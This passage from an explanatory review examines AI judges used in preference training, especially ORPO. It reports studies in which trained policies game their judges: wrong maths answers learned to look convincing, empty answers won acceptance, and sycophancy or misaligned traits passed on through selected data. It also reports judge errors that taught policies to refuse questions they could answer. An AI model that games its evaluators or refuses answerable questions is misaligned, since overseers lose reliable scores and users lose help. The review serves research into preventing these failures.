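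According to the paper's abstract, transmission strengthens over rounds, but this depends on the optimiser. The gap between the normal and swapped models grew in a second round under SFT for all three animals, but shrank under DPO, from 13.3 to 8.2 for cats on the study's preference scale. ORPO combines imitation with comparison, so neither result settles whether the gap would grow under ORPO.

The effect was also much weaker with a more typical judge, which read two sequences and named the one it preferred. When the judge's bias came only from its instructions, the normal model never beat the swapped one on cats and beat it only 12% of the time on lions. Magistrali and colleagues therefore show that labels can carry a hidden preference, but they don't show that ordinary AI labels usually carry one.

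Preference data selected with the help of one model can instil a trait in a student built on a different model. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports an experiment where a small OLMo model helped select 25,000 preference pairs from 740,000 existing ones. The selection favoured sycophancy or misaligned behaviour, although the pairs looked unrelated to either. DPO on the selected pairs increased the target trait in every student, including those built on other models. The trait came from selecting pairs that fit it, and a developer might make the same kind of selection by accident when filtering data with a biased model.

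The judge's origin mattered more in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026), which used GRPO without preference pairs. A student model wrote made-up syllables or numbers, and the judge, a copy of the student's base model with a preference for one animal, scored them by likelihood. The preference reached the student in 17 of 48 combinations of model, animal pair and type of text. The effects were small. A typical one changed the relative likelihood of two animal names by about 7%, and the student's answers rarely changed.

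Judges from a different model family produced no transfer that reached the study's threshold. Larger judges, even those from the student's own family, also failed to pass on the trait. Kim and Choi explain that different judges express the same preference through different strings, and only a judge closely related to the student favours the strings that shift the student's preference.

They also tested judges that preferred rude, harsh or persuasive answers. After 80 training steps, six of twelve combinations showed a clear effect, four towards the judge's preference and two away from it. The risk extends beyond favourite animals, but the direction of the effect is hard to predict.

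### ORPO's first results and circular evaluation

The evaluation behind ORPO's best-known early results was circular, because GPT-4 had labelled the training data and models from its family scored the trained models' outputs. If GPT-4 gives higher ratings to a certain tone or format for reasons unrelated to quality, a policy that learned that style from the labels would also score higher in the test.

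The size and even the direction of the overall bias are unclear. The newer AlpacaEval compared ORPO models' answers with GPT-4's own. Training on GPT-4's preferences would help the ORPO models, but a judge's preference for its own answers would help GPT-4.

Comparing ORPO with Zephyr is fairer than comparing it with Meta's Llama-2 chat models, because Zephyr was trained on the same UltraFeedback labels. But ORPO also imitated the chosen answers, some of which GPT-4 had written, while Zephyr used UltraFeedback only for DPO. If imitation passes on more of a judge's style than DPO does, as Li and colleagues' results suggest, the bias wouldn't cancel completely.

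The comparison on small OPT models has a similar problem, because Hong and colleagues trained the reward model used as the judge on the same preference dataset as the policies. They did this with both UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF. People labelled HH-RLHF, so evaluation can be circular even with human labels. IFEval avoids the problem because simple rules can check whether an answer follows its instructions, but they used it only for their two Mistral models.

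ORPO's gains may still be real. Gorbatovski and colleagues also found that ORPO clearly beat SFT, though they too trained on UltraFeedback. A stronger test would have human raters, or a model from another family, judge the same answers.

### When circular feedback does little harm

Replacing a model's own judgements with an outside judge's doesn't always help. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* reports that using a separate 34-billion-parameter reward model in the first round produced a policy with a win rate of 24.6%, compared with 27.9% when the model judged itself, perhaps because the outside judge favoured long answers. If a model already judges its own answers well, one or two rounds of self-judging can be reasonable, provided that someone else evaluates the result.

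Outside judges can also share the same mistakes. *OSReward* (2026) tested AI judges on whether computer-using agents had completed their tasks. A majority vote of the best three judges was only about one percentage point more accurate than the best single judge. In 99% of cases, at least one judge in the whole pool was right, but voting could not identify which one.

A small amount of independent feedback can still be useful. Chen and Pan froze the image judge after a short warm-up and had outside judges score one image in 16, mostly those where the policy's current judgement had drifted furthest from the frozen judge's. This worked better than having the outside judges score every image, apparently because the model's own frequent scores carried useful information. The same outside judges had been used to measure the original problem, but the method also improved results on two separate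 benchmarks.

Human labels can help correct a related judge's bias. Li and colleagues reduced GPT-4's bias towards related models from 17.8 points to 7.3 by adjusting its scores with a separate set of human-labelled examples. Changing the judge's prompt to discourage the bias did not reduce it (18.3 points).

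## How do trained models come to exploit an AI judge?

Training reinforces whatever an AI judge scores highly, including answers it scores highly by mistake. A little training against an imperfect score usually improves the policy, but more can make it worse while the score keeps rising. In one DPO experiment, the share of answers the AI judge accepted rose from 72% to 94% while accuracy stayed near 20%. A single offline pass of ORPO doesn't expose the policy to new mistakes by the judge, but the training data can already contain some.

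### Why more training can make answers worse

A judge's score reduces many qualities to one number. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out in the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that a valid proof and a fabricated argument can therefore receive the same score. This does little harm while fabricated arguments are rare, but training can make them common.

Suppose that a policy answers the South African question correctly 60% of the time and names Zuma 39% of the time. In the remaining 1%, it names Zuma and cites an invented government source. The judge gives these answers 1, 0 and 2 points, because it mistakes the citation for evidence. The best policy under the KL-penalised objective multiplies each starting probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and rescales the results, so a smaller $\beta$ means stronger optimisation:

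| $\beta$ | Average judge score | Correct answers | Wrong answers with an invented source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.62 | 60% | 1% |
| 1 | 0.85 | 78% | 4% |
| 0.5 | 1.03 | 83% | 10% |
| 0.25 | 1.47 | 52% | 47% |
| 0.125 | 1.98 | 2% | 98% |

At first, correct answers mostly replace plain wrong ones, because both are common. The invented source is too rare to matter until strong optimisation has multiplied its probability many times. The judge's score rises throughout, so it cannot be used to detect the turning point. Researchers call optimisation beyond that point *overoptimisation*.

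Random errors alone would not produce this fall in quality. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) works through the case where the score is the true quality plus independent noise. If both follow normal distributions with equal variance, an answer that scores 2 points above average is on average 1 point better than average. Choosing higher-scoring answers then still improves quality, but by less than the score suggests. For quality to fall, the errors have to be worst among the highest-scoring answers, as with the invented source.

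### Where is the turning point?

To find the turning point, researchers need a true score to compare with the one they optimise. Gao and colleagues let a 6-billion-parameter reward model stand in for people. It labelled 100,000 pairs, and smaller reward models learned from those labels. The researchers then optimised against the smaller models, using either PPO or best-of-$n$ sampling, which keeps the highest-scoring of $n$ answers. The large model's score, which they treated as the truth, rose and then fell. Writing $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, they found that it followed

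$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted to each reward model and method, and this $\beta$ is unrelated to the one in DPO. A larger $\alpha$ means faster initial gains, and a larger $\beta$ means the gains reverse sooner. The curves peak at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$ and $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. The researchers chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it correctly predicted results up to $n = 60{,}000$.

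Larger reward models and more labels gave higher true scores. A KL penalty only made training settle earlier, much like stopping the run early, and did not raise the true score at any given distance from the starting policy. The researchers warn that the penalty's effect may depend on their settings.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found a similar rise and fall without a reward model. They used DPO and two related methods to train Pythia models of three sizes on preferences between summaries of Reddit posts. GPT-4 then compared the models' summaries with the dataset's own. When the constraint on how far the policy could move was weak, most runs peaked within the first quarter of a single pass through the data. The smallest model, with one billion parameters, deteriorated soonest.

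New answers from these policies were never scored during training, so the policies cannot have learned to exploit weak points in the scoring as a PPO policy does. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) therefore treats the decline under DPO as a different problem, in which the policy overfits the dataset and can come to favour answers unlike any in it.

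As with likelihood displacement, the DPO loss doesn't control what happens to answers outside the pairs. Rafailov and colleagues give an example with three possible answers and two contradictory labels, one preferring the first answer to the second and the other the reverse. The loss is at its minimum when the first two answers each have a probability of 50%, but it is just as low when both are near 0% and the third, which neither label includes, is near 100%. They did not test ORPO, but its SFT term rules out the second solution on the training prompts by limiting how far the probability of the chosen answers can fall.

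More preference data helps, but slowly. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) derive that the largest achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\, K)}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL divergence that the policy may use. Once $K$ exceeds about $\log M$, more optimisation brings no further gain and may do harm. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 only doubles $\log M$, from 6.4 to 12.6, and raises the ceiling by about 40%. In tests with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the true standard, the formula explained about 95–99% of the variation in the best achievable gain, though a plain $\log M$ fitted almost as well. Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted existing answers instead of training a policy.

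In the experiments with reward models, the same model produced the labels and the true score. AI feedback also introduces the judge's biases, which more labels don't remove.

### A model that judged its own maths answers

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, measured what happens when the judge makes mistakes. Qwen3-4B answered grade-school maths questions from GSM8K and also served as the judge. In each round, it wrote four answers to each of 128 training questions. The judge saw the question, the final answer and the explanation, but not the correct answer. DPO then trained the policy to prefer accepted answers over rejected ones, for up to two rounds. Zhou also checked final answers against the known solutions, which neither the judge nor the training used.

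To create room for error, Zhou turned off the policy's reasoning and had it return only an answer and a short explanation in a fixed format. On the full test set of 1,319 questions, the judge's pass rate rose from 0.716 to 0.938, averaged over three training runs. Accuracy went from 0.209 to 0.202. In a longer test with five rounds, the pass rate stayed near 0.9 and accuracy did not clearly change.

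The gap between pass rate and accuracy has two parts. Write $a$ for accuracy, $F$ for the false-positive rate and $N$ for the share of correct answers that the judge rejects. The pass rate is $a(1-N) + (1-a)F$, and subtracting the accuracy gives

$$\text{gap} = (1-a)F - aN \;\le\; 1-a$$

Before training, the judge accepted 65.1% of wrong answers and rejected 3.6% of correct ones, so the gap was $0.791 \times 0.651 - 0.209 \times 0.036 \approx 0.51$. After training, in the run for which Zhou reports these details, it accepted 90.6% of wrong answers. That makes the gap about 0.72, close to the three-run average of 0.735.

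Zhou calls the bound falsifiable, but it is true by arithmetic, because no pass rate can exceed 1. The interesting result is how close training came to it:

| Policy and task | Accuracy before training | Largest possible gap | Gap after training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, maths, no reasoning | 20.9% | 79.1 points | 73.5 points | 90.6% |
| 8B, maths, no reasoning | 32.0% | 68.0 points | 62.0 points | 93.0% |
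| 4B, maths, with reasoning | 83.6% | 16.4 points | 8.6 points | 54.0% |
| 4B, TruthfulQA | 89.3% | 10.7 points | −4.1 points | – |

The effect was small when the policy could reason and absent on TruthfulQA, a test of factual questions. But the gap in the third row was small mainly because there were few wrong answers, and the judge still accepted more than half of them.

A control run used the same data and DPO procedure, but chose answers by whether they matched the known solution. Accuracy rose by about three percentage points, and the gap changed by less than one point. The inflation therefore came from training on the judge's verdicts, not from DPO alone.

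Before training, about 72% of the answers the judge accepted were wrong, as were about 97% of those it rejected. If the training pairs had similar error rates, most of them compared two wrong answers. Such a pair can teach the policy what makes a wrong answer acceptable to the judge, but not how to get the right one, which may be why the policy learned so little maths. After training, the wrong answers that the judge accepted were shorter on average and looked orderly, but had arithmetic errors.

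The policy did not learn to exploit the judge in every run. With Gemma-3-12B as both policy and judge, the pass rate rose from about 0.65 to between 0.81 and 0.86 in three of five runs, but not in the other two. Accuracy stayed near 0.24 throughout. The effect was weaker with Llama-3.1-8B, which accepted only 13% of its own wrong answers at the start.

### Why did adding judges not help?

An obvious defence is to add judges from other model families. Zhou had several models score the 4B policy's answers without any further training. The table shows the share of wrong answers that each accepted, for one training run:

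| Judge | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the policy's own judge | 65.1% | 90.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0% | 56.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76.4% | 91.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.9% | 76.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma all accept | 43.8% | 55.2% |

Training against one judge made judges that weren't used in training more likely to accept the model's errors. Requiring all three judges to agree still let through more than half of the wrong answers, and 65% on average over three runs.

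If the three judges had made mistakes independently, they would have unanimously accepted about 24% of wrong answers before training and 47% afterwards. This rate would have risen because training increased each judge's own false-positive rate. Shared mistakes explain the remaining wrong answers that all three accepted.

Using the three-judge panel to label the training pairs raised the panel's false-positive rate from 41% to 73%, and that of a Qwen3-14B judge outside the panel from 56% to 85%. Accuracy did not change. Zhou explains this with a model in which every judge is more likely to accept an answer the more plausible it looks. Training can then satisfy all of them by making wrong answers look more plausible. Changing the voting rule does not help if an extra vote in favour can never turn acceptance into rejection. A judge that runs a program or looks up a fact could avoid this problem,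 because its verdict depends on more than how plausible the answer looks.

Panels are not useless in general. Zhou notes earlier work in which ensembles of learned reward models reduced exploitation without eliminating it.

### Making the judge answer first

When Zhou told the judge to solve the problem itself and reject the policy's answer if unsure, the judge's false-positive rate was still 0.719. Zhou then required the judge to write down its own answer before comparing, and accepted the policy's answer only if the two matched. The false-positive rate fell to 0.012 on the same 128 test questions, even though the judge could still see the policy's answer.

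If the judge solves each problem independently and then compares answers, as instructed, it can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake. Its false-positive rate then cannot exceed its own error rate on those questions, which was about 0.07. Under the first instruction, its false-positive rate was 0.719, so it cannot have been following that procedure.

Hiding the policy's answer until the judge had solved the problem worked equally well. On the full test set, the judge then accepted 97% of correct answers and about 1% of wrong ones. Using these verdicts to choose the DPO pairs also prevented the inflation. The judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers over three training runs, though accuracy again stayed about the same.

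Zhou attributes the improvement to the order of the steps, but some of it may come from other changes. An exact comparison replaced the judge's own verdict, and in the Gemma experiment the solver could use up to 2,048 tokens with reasoning turned on, compared with 256 for the ordinary judge.

Having the judge write its own solution before grading also helps only if the judge can solve the task. In a coding test, Zhou had Qwen3-1.7B write 16 programs for each problem, with reasoning turned on, and picked one that the judge accepted. Even without training, this selection widened the gap between the judge's pass rate and the share of programs that worked. With a 1.7B judge, the gap grew from 0.20 with one candidate to 0.59 with 16. Writing a solution first reduced an 8B judge's gap from 0.38 to 0.23. The 1.7B judge's own solutions were mostly wrong, and its gap grew from 0.59 to 0.64.

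The judge could solve 93% of GSM8K problems because it was free to work through them, while the policy could not. A developer with such a judge could instead train the policy to imitate the judge's solutions. The fix is more useful when comparing answers takes little compute but the developer wants to keep the policy's own way of writing. It does not yet extend to essays or advice, where there is no single answer to match.

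### Which mistake does training find first?

A judge may have many weaknesses, and training does not necessarily find the worst one first. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on maths with GRPO, using the verdicts of seven judges. They looked at 14 known kinds of empty answer that judges sometimes accept, such as a bare claim to be correct.

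Training can reinforce an empty answer only if the policy writes it and the judge accepts it, so Lyu and colleagues multiplied the two rates. Suppose the policy writes one kind of empty answer 4% of the time and the judge accepts it 60% of the time, while the policy writes another kind 1% of the time and the judge accepts it 90% of the time. With 256 answers per training step, the first kind is rewarded about six times per step and the second about twice, so the first should spread sooner even though the judge rejects it more often.

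Exploitation occurred in 12 of the 36 main runs. The product correctly identified the first kind of empty answer to spread in all 12, while the judge's false-positive rate alone did so in only six. The researchers had planted empty answers in the policy's earlier fine-tuning data because the policy almost never wrote them without this. In three runs without planting, no exploitation appeared within 300 steps.

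The exploit also occurred only on hard questions. GRPO's rewards are relative to the group, so an accepted empty answer earns a large boost when the judge rejects most of the others. On easy questions, many correct answers earn the same reward, so an accepted empty answer gains little over them. Zhou also found the largest gaps where the policy was usually wrong, but the reason was different because DPO does not score answers relative to a group.

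### Correcting one bias can strengthen another

Developers often add a length penalty when they notice that a score favours long answers. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) show in *Reward Bias Substitution* that this can replace the length bias with another bias. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO on UltraFeedback prompts and subtracted points for every token. The grader was a learned eight-billion-parameter reward model, not a judge that writes out a verdict.

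With the strongest penalty, the average answer shrank from 204 tokens to 170, as intended. But the model's stated confidence in its answers rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, fell from 0.56 to 0.41. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. The penalty caused these changes, since confidence and TriviaQA accuracy stayed at their original levels in runs without it.

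The researchers conclude that optimisation shifted from making answers longer to making them more confident. One likely reason is that expressing doubt takes extra words, which the length penalty discourages, and reward models tend to score confident answers higher anyway.

They also prove that no test on a fixed set of answers can always distinguish a successful correction from one that only moves the bias. The same corrected reward model, with the same results on that set, can train different starting policies in different directions. A developer has to examine the trained policy's answers and measure traits the correction did not target. None of the 30 published corrections they surveyed came with enough evidence of this kind to show that it had worked.

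Their theory also covers DPO-like methods, but the training experiment used GRPO. For ORPO, a length filter on the preference pairs, like the one used for LLM-jp-4, might have a similar side effect. If the shorter answers that remain are also more confident, the SFT term would train the policy to imitate that confidence. No ORPO study has tested this.

### Optimisers attached to judges in production

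Similar failures have appeared outside research experiments. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes several months of running automated improvement loops for contract analysis, compliance review and code assessment. In these loops, one model repeatedly rewrote another's instructions, and the system kept the versions that scored best. The models' weights never changed, so these are examples of optimisation against a judge in general, not of preference training.

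In one case, the optimiser added vocabulary that the judge associated with good reasoning. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23% to 80%, but the system became no better at finding problems. In another case, a software fault had reversed some of the correct labels, and the optimiser deleted accurate compliance rules because following them lowered the score.

Wahi revised the scoring guide for a judge of code quality four times without improving the judge. Making the judge give its reasons before its score raised exact agreement with the reference scores from 43% to 52%. Most of those scores came from a model calibrated on human ratings, so it is less certain that the judge's agreement with people improved. Like Zhou's fix, this one restricts the order of the output, but the judge still reasons about the answer it is scoring instead of producing its own.

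The system now makes its final decision using fixed checks, such as whether a change preserves the required output format, and the judge cannot overrule a rejection. This is one developer's account, based mostly on small test sets. It is mainly useful for showing that faults in labels and scoring software can misdirect an optimiser just as a judge's biases can.

### What applies to ORPO?

Ordinary ORPO training is offline, so no judge rewards new behaviours that the policy develops during training. According to *Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (2025), fully online training with a family of methods related to DPO is vulnerable to exploitation, while training with a small number of offline rounds is much less vulnerable.

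A model can learn to exploit an AI judge in a few offline rounds. In Zhou's experiment, the judge labelled each batch before DPO trained on it, and the full effect appeared within two rounds. No comparable study of ORPO exists, so the claims about it below are inferences from its loss and from work on other methods.

ORPO might do worse than DPO on pairs like Zhou's, because it would also imitate the chosen answers, about 72% of which may be wrong. But at a low $\lambda$ it learns less from the contrast between chosen and rejected answers, and that contrast is what shows the model which answers convince the judge. It would take an experiment to find out which effect is larger.

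**Picking the best of many answers.** Developers often sample several answers and use the one the judge scores highest as the chosen answer in a preference pair. *OffSeeker* (2026), for example, trains a research agent with DPO by pairing its two highest-scoring attempts at each task with its two lowest-scoring ones. Sampling more answers raises the chance of finding an excellent one, but also of finding one that the judge overrates.

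Suppose that 1% of a policy's answers contain a flaw that always earns the top score. With $n$ samples per prompt, the chosen answer has the flaw with probability $1 - 0.99^n$. If the policy then writes flawed answers as often as it saw them among the chosen ones, and the developer repeats the process, the flaw spreads quickly:

| Samples per prompt | Chosen answers with the flaw, round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
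|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2% | 4% | 8% |
| 4 | 4% | 15% | 47% |
| 16 | 15% | 92% | Nearly 100% |

Real policies won't copy the chosen answers this exactly, and few flaws make an answer win every comparison. But the table shows why a spot check could easily miss a flaw in the first round that may dominate by the third. Each round also gives the judge new answers to misjudge, so repeated offline training gradually becomes more like online training.

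A policy can also learn a judge's biases, such as a preference for length, from ordinary pairs, because the chosen answers share the features the judge favours. Rafailov and colleagues found that smaller models and models under a tighter KL constraint relied more on length. The result for smaller models is a concern for ORPO, which developers often use to train them. Averaging over tokens gives ORPO some protection, but the SFT term still teaches the policy to write answers as long as the chosen ones.

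One advantage of offline training is that the developer can inspect the whole dataset before training starts. For questions with a definite answer, the judge can solve each one first, and the developer can drop pairs whose chosen answer doesn't match the judge's solution. For other questions, people can check a sample of the chosen answers, particularly those on hard prompts and those that beat many alternatives. Between rounds, the developer can have people or an independent test assess the policy's new answers. If the judge's scores have risen but the independent results have not, another round of labels from the same judge will probably make the problem worse.

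## Which lessons from an AI judge carry over to new situations?

A judge's verdicts tend to affect a policy's answers to new prompts when the verdicts follow a pattern the policy can detect, such as the subject of a question or the length of an answer. A verdict on a single answer mostly affects only the question it was about. In one experiment, a judge rejected eleven right answers about the capitals of former states, and the policy then refused 98% of new questions of that kind, although it retained the answers. In a test of ORPO with a written constitution, the trained models did better on safety benchmarks, but a judge found no improvement in how well they followed most of the principles.

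### An experiment on when to answer

In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". The model earned 1 point for an answer the grader accepted, 0 for one it rejected and 0.5 for "I don't know", so answering had the higher expected score only if the grader would accept the answer more than half the time. They completed 814 runs with different graders, each using 750 questions for training and about 750 others for testing.

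Suppose the policy samples eight answers about the capital of the Roman Empire, six of them "Rome" and two "I don't know". If the judge accepts "Rome", the average reward is 0.875, and GRPO makes "I don't know" less likely because it scored below average. If the judge rejects "Rome", the average is 0.125, and "I don't know" becomes more likely.

One grader was an answer key, and another was a judge that saw the reference answer. Claude Sonnet 5.5, a much stronger model than the policies, and five open models with 8 to 13 billion parameters judged without seeing the reference answer. The open models estimated the probability that each answer was correct. At the usual threshold of 0.5, the Qwen judge accepted 70–80% of the untrained policies' answers, many of them wrong, and the policies trained with it learned to answer every question.

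Yue and Vance therefore raised the thresholds. At the *strict* setting, a judge accepted only 35% of the untrained policy's answers. At the *matched* setting, it accepted as many answers as were correct according to the answer key.

### Verdicts on single answers

To test whether isolated mistakes carry over, the researchers built a grader that accepted an arbitrary but fixed 35% of wrong question-and-answer combinations, so its mistakes had no pattern. After the policy had trained with this grader, the grader accepted 83–85% of the policy's wrong answers to training questions, so the policy had learned which wrong answers earned a reward. On new questions, the grader accepted 35–36% of the policy's wrong answers, the rate expected by chance.

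Real judges had a similar effect. A judge accepted its own policy's wrong answers more often than other judges did, by 34 percentage points on training questions and 3 points on new ones. So a judge that wrongly accepts "Jacob Zuma" would probably teach the policy to repeat that answer, but not to name former presidents of other countries.

Correct verdicts on single answers did not carry over much either. Yue and Vance compared each trained policy with the untrained model following a simple rule. The untrained model answered each question 32 times and abstained as often as the trained policy did, on the questions where its answers agreed least. Policies trained with the answer key scored 0.8 points below this rule on a 100-point scale. Those trained by Sonnet scored 0.3 points above it, and those trained by the judge with the reference answer scored 1.0 above, but neither gain was clearly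 different from zero.

Training corrected a few answers to new questions but made nearly as many correct ones wrong. Yue and Vance estimate that the grader's knowledge accounted for about one corrected answer in a hundred. They explain that a reward can only select among answers the policy already gives, and the grader isn't available when the policy answers a new question. The policy instead learns to use its own uncertainty, and can then do in one attempt what previously took 32.

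Part of this explanation doesn't apply to ORPO, because the chosen answers can come from a stronger model. The SFT term can then teach the policy an answer it would never have produced. But learning who leads South Africa does little to help it answer who leads Brazil, so what it learns this way may still be mostly limited to the questions in the dataset. This is an inference, since Yue and Vance did not test ORPO.

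### How twelve verdicts removed a category

Of the 750 training questions in one dataset, 17 asked for the capital of a former state. Llama answered 12 of these correctly, but the strict Qwen judge rejected 11 of those 12. It rejected "Rome" for the Roman Republic even though it gave the answer a 0.96 probability of being right, because the strict threshold was above 0.98.

The researchers then asked Llama for the capitals of 270 former states and 65 present-day ones, none of which had appeared in training. Before training, Llama gave the correct capital for 187 of the former states and all 65 present-day ones. Afterwards, it answered "I don't know" for 98% of those 187 former states, but for only 1% of the present-day ones.

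To test whether the twelve verdicts caused this, Yue and Vance copied a judge's verdicts into a fixed grader and changed only those twelve. The table shows how many of the unseen former-state capitals the policy refused, out of those it had known:

| Policy and setting | None of the twelve rejected | Four rejected | Eight rejected | All twelve rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, matched | 5% | – | – | 90% |
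| Llama, strict | 31% | 85% | 91% | 97% |
| Qwen, strict | 15% | 41% | 81% | 76% |

The first row is the most striking, because the grader was lenient overall. Each figure in it averages three runs, which ranged from 0% to 13% for one figure and from 79% to 100% for the other. All these policies abstained on only 6–8% of ordinary test questions, so the overall abstention rate would not have revealed the problem.

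The policy also distinguished former-state capitals from present-day ones more sharply than its judge did. At the strict setting, the OLMo judge rejected 84% of the former-state capitals that Llama got right and 46% of the present-day ones. The policy trained with this judge refused 89% and 5%, respectively. Average reward explains part of the difference. When the judge accepts 16% of answers, answering earns 0.16 on average, while "I don't know" earns 0.5. When it accepts 54%, answering earns 0.54, slightly more than "I don't know". But Llama refused 85% of former-state questions even when the grader had accepted eight of the twelve training answers, so average reward isn't the full explanation. A rule based on expected reward also didn't explain the differences between judges.

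When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", the Llama policy trained by the strict Qwen judge gave the right capital for 94% of the questions it had refused, so it had retained most of that knowledge. When it was forced to answer every test question, the results showed that training with this judge had lowered accuracy by only 1.8 percentage points. The loss may have been small because of the KL penalty. In two Llama runs without one, training with a lenient judge roughly halved accuracy, from 74.9% to 38.6%. ORPO has no KL penalty, so a developer shouldn't assume that it would preserve knowledge as well.

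The loss extended beyond former states. After training with strict judges, Llama refused 83% of a set of new questions of the form "In what country is X?" that it had reliably answered before training. It refused 42% after equally strict random rejections and 3% after training with the answer key. Strictness alone therefore caused some of the refusals, and the judges' selection of which answers to reject caused the rest.

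The matched setting is closer to what a developer would choose, and the results there were less consistent. The Qwen and Mistral judges led Llama to refuse 42% and 38% of the questions about former-state capitals on average, but individual runs ranged from 10% to 68%. With the Gemma and OLMo judges, the losses were only 3% and 7%.

Even training with an answer key can make a policy refuse too often. On one dataset, simple text matching rejected 37–39% of correct answers because they were worded differently from the key. Both these errors and the refusals occurred across all kinds of question. Llama abstained on 70% of new questions, and four of six Qwen runs answered "I don't know" to every question.

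Yue and Vance suggest that, before training, developers collect the answers the policy gives consistently, have the judge score them, and count the rejections for each kind of question. The categories must be narrow enough to separate, for example, former states from other countries in questions about capitals. Judges rejected only 18% of Llama's consistent right answers to capital questions, the lowest share of ten question types, because most were about familiar countries, but Llama still lost its right answers about former states. In offline ORPO training, a developer can count the rejections in the finished dataset.

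### A jury of judges and the policy's own majority answer

Combining judges did not solve the problem. Yue and Vance trained policies on the majority verdict of all five small judges at the strict setting, and Qwen and Llama refused to name 85% and 95%, respectively, of the capitals of former states that they could name before. The judges tended to reject the same right answers. When one judge rejected a right answer, at least two of three others did so too in 76–88% of cases.

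Overall, though, the jury was better than its members at telling right answers from wrong ones. A less strict jury would have rejected only two to four of the twelve crucial answers, but the researchers did not train with it.

Training worked better without a judge. Before training, the policy answered each question 32 times. If at least 20 answers agreed, the majority answer became the accepted one. Otherwise, only "I don't know" earned a reward. On new questions, policies trained this way scored on average just 0.2 points below those trained with the answer key, and they refused only 9–11% of the questions about capitals of former states.

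This works only if the policy's agreement with itself is a good guide to accuracy. It was not for Qwen on TriviaQA, where answers backed by 20 to 25 of the 32 samples were right 47% of the time. The policy answered too often and scored 3.4 points below the one trained with the answer key. Requiring 27 matching answers fixed this, but finding the right cut-off takes some labelled examples. Better graders still helped. Sonnet's policies scored 2.0 points more than those trained on their own majority answers, and the judge with the reference answer added 3.1.

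### Length and form

Answer length carried over strongly. Yue and Vance built a grader that usually accepted wrong answers if they had at least five words. Answers to new questions also got longer in all eight runs, and the effect was 67% as large as on the training questions. The corresponding figure for the arbitrary mistakes was 1%.

A judge's preference for a certain form of answer can help. With the OLMo judge, Llama began to answer one dataset in full sentences, which made its answers about twice as long, and it correctly answered about a third of the questions it had previously got wrong. The researchers read 14 of these newly correct answers and found that most were real corrections, though a few had benefited from generous marking.

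This may explain why the judge accepted more wrong maths answers from Zhou's policy on test questions as well as training ones. An orderly explanation can make many different wrong answers look convincing. Wording and length are probably also the features most likely to carry over in ORPO, because of the SFT term.

Yue and Vance's findings come from short factual questions, and it is unclear how far they apply to advice or refusals of harmful requests. Yue and Vance began to test this with 1,200 harmless requests in ten categories. The judges' mistaken rejections were not concentrated in any category, so the researchers had no blind spot to study and did not train a policy.

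### ORPO with constitutional principles

Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested ORPO directly in *C3AI*. They started from a Llama-3-8B model that had already been through ORPO and trained it further on 11,230 conversations from the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF. A judge used a randomly drawn principle to choose the better of the two existing answers. One version used 58 principles from Anthropic's constitution, and the other used 15 of them.

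The researchers selected the 15 by checking which principles led the judge to pick the same answers in 300 conversations. They grouped similar principles, then removed any that were redundant or did not fit consistently into a group.

| Test | Starting model | 58 principles | 15 principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resisting jailbreaks (higher is better) | 0.447 | 0.580 | 0.679 |
| Handling requests for misuse (higher is better) | 0.493 | 0.700 | 0.688 |
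| Exaggerated safety (lower is better) | 0.560 | 0.420 | 0.390 |
| General knowledge, MMLU (higher is better) | 0.658 | 0.660 | 0.663 |
| Mathematics, GSM8K (higher is better) | 0.460 | 0.492 | 0.484 |

These gains are encouraging because the safety tests came from a separate benchmark, and the models became less likely to refuse harmless requests. But the experiment doesn't show how much the principles contributed, because it didn't include a run with plain SFT on the chosen answers or with ORPO on HH-RLHF's original human labels. With one model per constitution, the advantage of 15 principles over 58 could also be partly due to chance.

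The second evaluation was less favourable. For each of the 58 principles, Llama-3-8B compared the trained models' answers to 300 new requests with the starting model's. On average, the trained models won only 45.5% and 45.9% of comparisons. They did best on avoiding aggression (about 63%) and avoiding the impression of medical authority (62–63%), and worst on principles such as putting humanity first (about 24%) and being friendly (23–26%).

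Kyrychenko and colleagues conclude that the models learned specific, negatively worded rules more easily than positively worded, abstract ones, but much of the variation may come from how the judge reacts to wording. The 58-principle model won 57.7% of comparisons when the instruction was to choose the answer that is "most harmless, helpful, and honest", but only 33.7% when it was to choose "the most helpful, honest, and harmless", which means the same thing. The worst result, 21–23%, also counts against their conclusion, because it was on a principle they had classified as negatively worded.

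Llama-3-8B is the only judge that the researchers name, so it probably labelled the training pairs as well as judging the results. The policy was also based on Llama-3-8B, which could inflate the win rates and makes the low averages more surprising. The averages may be low because the models learned the cautious style of the chosen answers, which improved safety but made the models seem less friendly. ORPO's SFT term would encourage this imitation.

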